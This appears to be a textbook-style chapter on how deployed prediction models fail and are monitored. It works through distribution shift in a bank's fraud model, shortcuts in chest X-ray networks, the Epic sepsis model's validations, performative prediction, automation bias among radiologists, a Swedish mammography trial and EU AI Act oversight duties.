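Distribution shift can start with a change in the mix of inputs, $p(x)$, in how common each label is, $p(y)$, or in the relation between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$. Real shifts often combine these changes, but each kind needs a different fix.

| What changes | Example for the bank's fraud model | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs | Customers start to pay abroad more often | Collect labels for the cases that have become common |
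| Base rate | Fraud falls from 0.5% to 0.1% of payments | Correct the probabilities and the threshold |
| Relation between input and label | Criminals start using a kind of payment that used to be honest | Retrain on recent labels |

The bank's model flags 80% of frauds and 2% of honest payments. If frauds fall from 500 to 100 per 100,000 payments, it flags 80 frauds and 1,998 honest payments, and the share of flags that are correct drops from 16.7% to about 3.8%. The AUC stays the same because it does not depend on the base rate. At $200 for each missed fraud and $5 for each review, the model saves the bank about $5,600 instead of $68,000.

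The review threshold is also wrong after such a fall in the fraud rate. Elkan's correction for a new base rate turns a prediction of 2.5% into about 0.5%, so the bank would spend $5 reviewing that payment to prevent an expected loss of $1. It should review only the payments that the old model scores above about 11%. This correction needs no retraining, but it works only if the remaining frauds look like the earlier ones.

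A change in the mix of inputs can worsen the results of a model that was always weak on some cases. The bank's model caught 90% of frauds on domestic payments and 25% on foreign ones. If the foreign share of frauds rises from 16% to 50%, recall falls from 80% to about 58%, even though the model gives each payment the same score as before.

A change in the relation between input and label is the hardest kind to notice. Suppose small payments to a streaming service were nearly always legitimate until criminals began using them to test stolen card numbers. The payments look the same as before, so the model still gives them low fraud scores. Those scores are now wrong, and the business can find this out only from new labels.

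### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained an image network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH to detect pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

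In the training data, pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a program that ranked X-rays only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861. A network that the researchers trained to recognise the hospital from the picture was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank patients within it, and the pneumonia model's AUC was only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients.

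Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by building training sets in which only the pneumonia rate at each hospital varied. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model's score rose on new X-rays from those two hospitals but not on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the controlled comparison makes the shortcut the most likely cause.

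Some models learn shortcuts from signs of treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which shows up on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network whose AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.940 on X-rays with a drain and 0.770 on those without. It did best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated, who need it least. Early COVID-19 models had a similar fault. According to *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, one learned to tell whether patients were lying down or standing up, because those lying down were more likely to be ill.

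Those results came from older image networks. Researchers have since tested models pretrained on much larger collections of medical images and text, and found that the problem is often smaller but still present. Pedersen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of one such model, MedCLIP, and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap is uncertain because, of five images they examined by eye, three showed no collapsed lung but contained a drain that an automatic labeller had missed. The classifier was also overconfident in its probabilities.

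*RoentMod* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which an image generator adds one disease to an X-ray that showed none. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, should not change the predicted chance of a hernia. In all the models tested, including two large pretrained ones, adding one disease changed the predictions for the others. These results are weaker evidence than errors on real patients, because an edited image may differ from the original in unintended ways and some diseases occur together.

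Tests at other hospitals still show large drops in performance. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models tested on a new collection of X-rays usually still found most of the sick patients but wrongly flagged many more healthy ones. The size of the drop depended more on the pair of collections than on the network's design. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), a standard network for detecting tuberculosis performed almost perfectly on held-out X-rays from its training source but much worse on two outside groups of patients.

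### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The hospital shortcut lowered the loss on the training data, so most networks trained on those data would tend to use it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a different problem, which they call underspecification. Many functions may fit the training data and the test set equally well, and an arbitrary detail of training then determines which one the builder gets.

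Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on clean test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. A copy's accuracy on the clean images did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

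Similar differences appeared in a model meant to detect diabetic eye disease in clinics. D'Amour and colleagues compared copies of the model on photographs from four types of camera used in training and a fifth that was not. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic with the fifth type of camera would have received different probabilities depending on which copy the developer shipped.

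Pretraining on more data improved accuracy more than consistency. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network that had already learned from 300 million images. These copies were far more accurate on damaged images than the smaller network, but their accuracy on low-contrast images still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on clean images.

These results are from 2020, and later studies only partly update them. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On a set of yes-or-no questions, all five copies scored close to 85%, but any two of them disagreed on about 5% of the answers. When the task was to choose the likelier cause or effect of an event, they disagreed on about a third. This shows that the problem affects individual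 decisions, but RoBERTa-large dates from 2019, so it doesn't show how large the problem is in current language models.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 vision-language models to see whether newer and larger ones rely on shortcuts. These models learn from captioned images and classify a new image by matching it to written descriptions. In one test, the models had to identify the type of car pasted onto a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. A model that relied on the surroundings would mistake a pickup truck on a city street for a city car. Each model's score was its accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of car type, background and object.

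Larger models did better on ordinary images, but size had almost no correlation with the score on the car test. When only the size of the image network changed, a larger network raised ordinary accuracy by 2.6 points on average and lowered the worst-group score by 4.2 points, although about half of the individual comparisons went the other way. Three models with ordinary accuracy between 83% and 85% scored 31%, 74% and 86% on the car test.

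Careful selection of training data made more difference. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the car test, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The car images are artificial and the largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest systems of 2026. Still, they show that a builder cannot choose a reliable model by its average score alone. A builder who trains several copies should compare them on hard cases that resemble the intended use, such as data from a new camera or hospital.

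### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software more than half of American hospitals use, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the first version on 405,000 patient encounters.

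In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The hospital raised an alert at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended, with these results:

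| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had themselves recognised many of the 843 patients it correctly flagged, and only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the labels. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis, which is a form of leakage. The Michigan researchers used a definition of sepsis closer to that of federal health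 agencies and left out scores from after a clinician had acted.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the hospital had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The low threshold does not explain the low AUC, which covers every threshold. Local tuning might have helped, and later results support that view. The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

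Epic's second version of its sepsis model, released in 2022, replaced the weighted sum with boosted trees and let each hospital adjust the model using its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the new version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston.

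| Test | AUC | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| First version, Wong and colleagues | 0.65 to 0.84 | 7% to 14% |
| Second version, Wong and colleagues | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Second version, Tuttle and colleagues, one score per stay | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Second version, Tuttle and colleagues, every score | 0.62 | 4% |

The second version is clearly better, but much of its apparent accuracy depends on how accuracy is measured. The usual method judges the model on one score per hospital stay. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This ignores earlier false alarms for patients who later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for a false alarm. When the researchers instead checked whether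 sepsis followed each score within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every correct one.

Even a well-tuned version needs an alert threshold set locally. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the alert at a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another. Measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, retrained the second version on local records and ran it silently on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts. Its AUC was 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three standard definitions. None of these studies measured whether the alerts saved lives.

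### Predictions that change the data

The four-system study by Wong and colleagues took place after the alerts had gone live, which could have affected its labels. Patients counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore turn a patient into a recorded case of sepsis and make the alert look correct. The rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small in this study.

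Juan Perdomo and other computer scientists named this kind of influence performative prediction in 2020. The usual learning problem assumes one fixed source of cases. In theirs, the source depends on the model in use. If $D(f)$ is the distribution of cases that arises when people use the model $f$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathrm{PR}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(f)}\big[\mathrm{loss}(f(x),\,y)\big]$$

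Traffic forecasts can change the traffic they predict. Suppose that when an app predicts a journey of $t$ minutes on a road, some drivers change their route and the journey takes $60 - 0.5t$ minutes. A forecast of 20 leads to a journey of 50. If the app then forecasts 50, the journey takes 35, and later rounds give 42.5, 38.75 and so on, until the forecast settles at 40, which is correct. If drivers react more strongly, so that the journey takes $100 - 1.5t$ minutes, 40 is still a correct forecast, but each update swings further away from it. Perdomo's group proved that repeated retraining settles down if the loss meets certain conditions and the data respond weakly enough to the model.

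*Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued this influence makes reliable economic forecasts impossible. Later scholars disagreed because a forecast can allow for its own effect, as the traffic example shows. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions affect the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

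A recommendation system can make accurate predictions partly because it influences what people watch. Someone who watches two cooking videos is shown more of them and watches some, which gives the next model more evidence of an interest in cooking. The predictions may be correct every time, but the records never show whether the person would have preferred music.

Predictive policing can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other. If the department splits ten patrols between them in proportion to those records, and each patrol records five crimes, the new totals are 30 and 20. The false three-to-two ratio persists however often the department retrains its model. If the department sends every patrol to the district with the higher prediction, the other district's recorded crime falls to zero.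 Counting only crimes that residents report would weaken this feedback loop, though reporting rates differ between districts.

In medicine, a prediction can cause harm and appear more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that treats every patient with a certain late-stage cancer with radiotherapy. To spare some patients the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so these patients would have benefited most.

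Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survive six months. Without it, only 30 of the fast group do, so the new policy of withholding it from them leads to 20 more deaths within six months. The model's AUC still rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

Conversely, a useful model can look worse after launch because people act on its predictions and prevent some of the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a model identifies 100 people with a 30% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk, and doctors give the first group a drug that halves their risk. The drug prevents 15 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would withdraw this model while keeping the harmful cancer model.

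Checking calibration would reveal a change in both cases, since the predictions for the affected group no longer match its outcomes. Retraining is the obvious response, but it would make things worse in the cancer case, because the new model would correctly predict 30% survival for untreated fast tumours and so seem to confirm the decision not to treat them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after launch, using it has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for the decision. Their proofs assume that doctors previously treated all patients alike and that the model adds one yes-or-no fact about each. Real practice is more complicated, but the examples show that measuring accuracy after launch cannot replace comparing patients' outcomes with and without the model.

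A self-fulfilling prediction can prevent doctors from learning even when it changes no outcome. If they withdraw treatment from a patient whom a model predicts will die, the death fits the prediction, and they don't find out whether treatment would have worked, even if the patient would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* therefore includes such cases in its definition. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* adds that a treatment may improve over the years without anyone noticing that it could now help the patients the model excludes.

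### Monitoring when labels arrive late or never

Fraud labels can arrive weeks late, and blocked payments never get them, so the bank needs some checks that work without labels and a way to obtain the labels that blocking prevents.

The fastest check compares this week's inputs and scores with those from the test period. It can detect a field that has gone blank, a new country or an unusual number of high scores on the day they appear. The share of payments flagged also gives a rough estimate of the base rate. If the model still catches 80% of frauds and flags 2% of honest payments, a flagged share $a$ implies a fraud rate of

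$$b = \frac{a - 0.02}{0.78}$$

When fraud falls to 0.1%, the share of payments flagged falls only from 2.39% to 2.08%, even though the model has lost most of its value. The flagged share can also mislead if the model's errors change. If fraud falls to 0.1% while the share of honest payments flagged rises to 2.3%, the total flagged share is 2.38%, so the bank would conclude that nothing had changed. If criminals imitate honest payments well, checks on inputs and scores cannot detect the change in how inputs relate to labels. Testing many fields also produces false alarms. With 200 fields that each have a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the bank would get about two a day.

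Labelling a sample of recent cases reveals errors that those checks miss. A plain random sample finds few of them when the outcome is rare. Among 1,000 of the payments that the bank's model let through, only about one would be fraudulent. The bank can instead sample from the 2,000 payments that scored between 1% and 2.5%. In the test, 60 of these were fraudulent. That is 3%, twice the rate the model had predicted, so investigating 1,000 of them should turn up about 30 frauds. The bank would count each one twice to allow for the half it did not check. It would still learn little about the other 40 missed frauds, which were spread among the 95,610 payments that scored below 1%. Investigators may also fail to recognise a new kind of fraud in the payments they check.

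A business can exempt a small random group of cases from the model's decisions to see what happens when nobody acts on the predictions, as the lender does with its sample of loans it would normally refuse. If the bank takes no action on a random 1% of flagged payments, it lets through about 24 in every 100,000 payments. Four of these would be frauds, costing $800, and the bank would save $120 in reviews. Collecting 100 such frauds would take 2.5 million payments and cost about $17,000 after the savings on reviews. The next model can also train on these cases, whose outcomes were not affected by the current model's decisions.

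A hospital cannot ethically withhold a treatment known to work, but it can hide the model's score for a random group of patients and let doctors decide as they did before. Comparing deaths between these patients and the rest would have exposed the problem with the cancer model. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in later training to outcomes that a model influenced. This requires some outcomes that the model did not influence, which the exempt group provides. The group is usually too small to show what happens to rare kinds of patient. The comparison can also be misleading if the model affects the exempt patients too, for example because doctors learn from its scores and then treat those patients differently.

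The bank should decide in advance which results will lead it to correct or retrain the model. It should correct the probabilities when the base rate changes, and retrain when missed frauds rise in the labelled sample. Regular retraining makes sense where labels arrive quickly, as with the click model of Ploshkin and colleagues, which lost some of its advantage each day without updates. Reacting to every fluctuation can do harm. Liu's corrections based on six hours of clicks made calibration worse about a third of the time. Any trigger that depends on labels is also delayed until the labels arrive.

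Retraining produces a different model, even if its test score is the same. Because of underspecification, builders should repeat the tests on groups, rare cases and new sites before they replace the old version, and run the new one in shadow first. Dutta and colleagues ran their model silently and found no decline in its weekly accuracy between March and August 2024. That is reassuring about the inputs and the hospital's routines, but a silent run cannot show the effects of the model's alerts, because no doctor saw them.

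The last safeguard is to let the model abstain, which means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically. Suppose that blocking an honest payment costs the bank $50 in lost custom, and that the earlier costs still apply. For a payment with fraud probability $p$, the expected costs are

$$\text{approve: } 200p, \qquad \text{block: } 50(1-p), \qquad \text{review: } 5$$

Approving a payment costs the bank least when the estimated probability of fraud is below 2.5%, and blocking it costs least above 90%, so the bank should review the payments in between. This rule depends on calibrated probabilities, and a shift in the data can make them inaccurate. A model that relies on a shortcut may also be confidently wrong and never abstain. Builders can train several copies with different random seeds and abstain when they disagree. This helps with unfamiliar inputs, but the copies may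 all have learned the same shortcut.

Abstaining also has a drawback when the skipped cases are important. Epic recommends ignoring the second sepsis model's scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition during that hour without a blood count, so the model could not give a usable warning for them. Wong and colleagues left these patients out when they calculated the model's accuracy. A hospital that tracks only the scores it uses would also miss them, so it should count the cases in which the model abstained and record what happened to those patients.

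## People reviewing the model's predictions

When a model abstains on uncertain cases, a person decides them, and in fields such as medicine a person usually makes the final decision on every case. Review catches errors only if the reviewer can tell a wrong prediction from a right one.

### What a reviewer can and cannot see

Suppose an analyst at the bank opens a payment that the model has scored at 8%. She sees the amount, the shop, the customer's recent purchases and the score. If the model is a large network, she cannot see why it gave that score. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page about the EU's law on AI, gives this as a reason for regulation, because without knowing the reason for a decision, it is hard to judge whether a system has treated someone unfairly.

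An analyst reviewing a payment can investigate it from the beginning, so that the model's score only determines which payments she looks at, or she can accept the score, in which case her review adds nothing. She helps most when she can get information the model did not have, for example by phoning the customer.

False alarms make it hard for analysts to keep investigating carefully. Five of every six flags in the bank's test were false, so an analyst who cleared every flag without looking would be right 83% of the time. If tired analysts mistakenly cleared a quarter of the 400 flagged frauds, the bank would lose another $20,000 per 100,000 payments, raising its total cost from $31,950 to $51,950. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss more frauds.

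Some faults cannot be detected from any single case. Doctors saw the Epic sepsis alerts one patient at a time, so they could not tell that most were false. A doctor reading one patient's health-care score also could not discover that the software used cost as a proxy label for need.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the ratings up. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

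| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but they probably overstate how often it does so in clinics. Working systems make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

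A missing warning can mislead people too. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

### A model more accurate than most of its users

People can also go wrong by giving a good model too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Depending on the round, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predicted probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists.

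The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88, so the radiologists had information that the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never received, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

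The average hid gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people combine two opinions:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{both}}}{1-p_{\text{both}}} = d\,\log\frac{p_{\text{own}}}{1-p_{\text{own}}} + b\,u$$

Here $p_{\text{own}}$ is the radiologist's estimate without the AI, $p_{\text{both}}$ is the estimate with it, and $u$ is the extra evidence in the AI's prediction. Someone who combined their own estimate with that evidence perfectly would have $b = d = 1$. The radiologists had $d$ close to 1 and $b$ below 1, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also calculated $u$ as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

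Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease, and a faint shadow on one patient's X-ray leads the radiologist to estimate a 70% chance of it. The AI also predicts 70%, based only on the same shadow. The right answer is still 70%, because the AI has added no new evidence. A radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent multiplies the odds, 7/3 times 7/3, and arrives at about 84%. Giving the AI's opinion half its weight leads to 78%, still too high. If radiologists' only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, its help would still improve their decisions, but counting the same evidence twice can make its help harmful.

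Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should give most cases to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. That conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make mistakes when they use the AI's predictions. The radiologists in the study had seen only fifty practice examples of the AI's output, and the AI was a model from 2019.

Reviewers' behaviour changes with longer use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.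 The radiologists may have learned when the software was right, or they may have stopped checking. A hospital cannot tell which from agreement rates alone, but it could find out by having a separate panel reread a random sample of the scans on which radiologist and software agreed.

### Results across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are given in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations so that experiments with different scales can be compared.

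| Comparison | Effect of combining people and AI (g) |
|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI help improved people's results on average, but using only the person or only the AI, whichever was better, would have improved them more. One experiment that used the same design for different tasks shows why. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong. With 100 hotel reviews, the score could have dropped from 73% to 69% because people changed 20 of the AI's answers, correcting 8 and making 12 wrong.

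The pooled experiments may not represent how people use AI in practice. Researchers chose the tasks, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving some parts to people and others to the AI. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to rely on.

These findings matter for public policy because many governments treat a human reviewer as the main safeguard. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people cannot do what most of the policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies can cause harm, because a nominal reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for its errors. Green proposes that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at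 all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and that the public should then review and approve the plan democratically before the agency adopts the system.

Requiring evidence is sensible, but poor results from review do not always mean that an agency should drop the model. If the agency would otherwise use staff without a model, the relevant comparison is the +0.64. Reviewers can also help in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. For example, the Dutch parents whom a system wrongly accused of fraud needed someone with the authority to correct their records.

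### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening provides the best evidence that people and a model can work well together. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on 105,934 Swedish women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, software first gave each examination a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

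| Measure | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found that the number of readings fell by 44.3%. If standard screening takes two readings, that leaves 1.11 readings per examination, so roughly one examination in nine went to a second radiologist.

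Interval cancers are found between screenings, because screening missed them or they grew quickly afterwards. Their rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data were consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial ruled out a rise of more than 20%, as it was designed to do.

AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some were caught early, but others might never have harmed the patient. This is less of a concern because the gain in sensitivity came from invasive cancers, not from those still confined to where they began. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

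This trial differed from the less successful experiments in several ways. The score determined how much human attention each examination received, but a radiologist still read every image and could check a flagged area by looking at it. Errors occurred at their natural rate in real patients, rather than in 12 of 40 cases. Because these features were combined, the trial cannot show which mattered most. It also had no group that relied on AI alone, so it does not contradict Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that combinations of humans and AI usually perform worse than the better of the two alone.

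Another way to avoid automation bias is to hide the AI's result from the people reviewing the same case. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. Examinations above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them. The researchers found that this worked better than conventional double reading, though it doesn't save the radiologists any reading time.

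The bank could borrow from both designs by having analysts record a first judgement before they see the score. It could also add confirmed past frauds to the review queue to measure how many the analysts catch. If they cleared 10 of 50 planted frauds, their estimated miss rate would be 20%, give or take about 11 points.

Regular use of AI may weaken the skills that reviewers need. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a study of 1,443 colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without such software, the share was 28.4% in the three months before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. This study was not randomised, so differences in the patients or the season may explain part of the fall.

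### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

Developers often add explanations so that reviewers can judge a prediction for themselves. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that influenced the prediction most. Methods such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed. LIME changes the input in small ways, records the new predictions, and fits a simple weighted sum to them.

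Researchers should test explanations of a model's predictions by whether they help reviewers reject more wrong predictions without also rejecting more right ones. Overall accuracy can rise even when explanations fail this test. Suppose a bank's model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without explanations, reviewers accept 64 of the right answers and correct 10 of the wrong ones, for a score of 74. With persuasive explanations, they accept 76 right answers but correct only 4 wrong ones, for a score of 80. They now catch fewer than half as many errors, and the bank could have got the same 80 from the model alone.

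Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Sánchez writes that explanations generated after a prediction only approximate the model's calculation, that small changes to the input can alter them, and that different explanation methods can contradict each other about the same prediction.

Explanations are more promising when they make a prediction quicker to check. A mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look. If the explanation is that someone used a card in two distant countries within an hour, an analyst can check it, but the analyst can do little with a note that the type of shop added 0.4 to the score. Checking a whole diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as reaching one. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written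 cases and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

Explanations may help developers more than reviewers. A developer who looked at saliency maps for hundreds of chest X-rays might notice that the model relied on drains. But no explanation of the health-care scores would have shown that the label was wrong, because past costs did predict future costs well.

### Legal duties on data and oversight

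The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that score credit applicants or sort job applications. The Act exempts fraud detection from the credit category, so the bank's payment model would not count as high-risk under that category.

Article 10 covers the data used for training, validation and testing. Developers must document where the data came from and how they labelled them, and state their assumptions about what the data measure. They must also look for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The duty to state assumptions applies to proxy labels, so the maker of the health-care software would have had to write down that it used cost to measure need.

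Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, though. In a trial Sánchez describes, all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, but those who received wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch, and Green wants agencies to produce evidence of how many they do catch.

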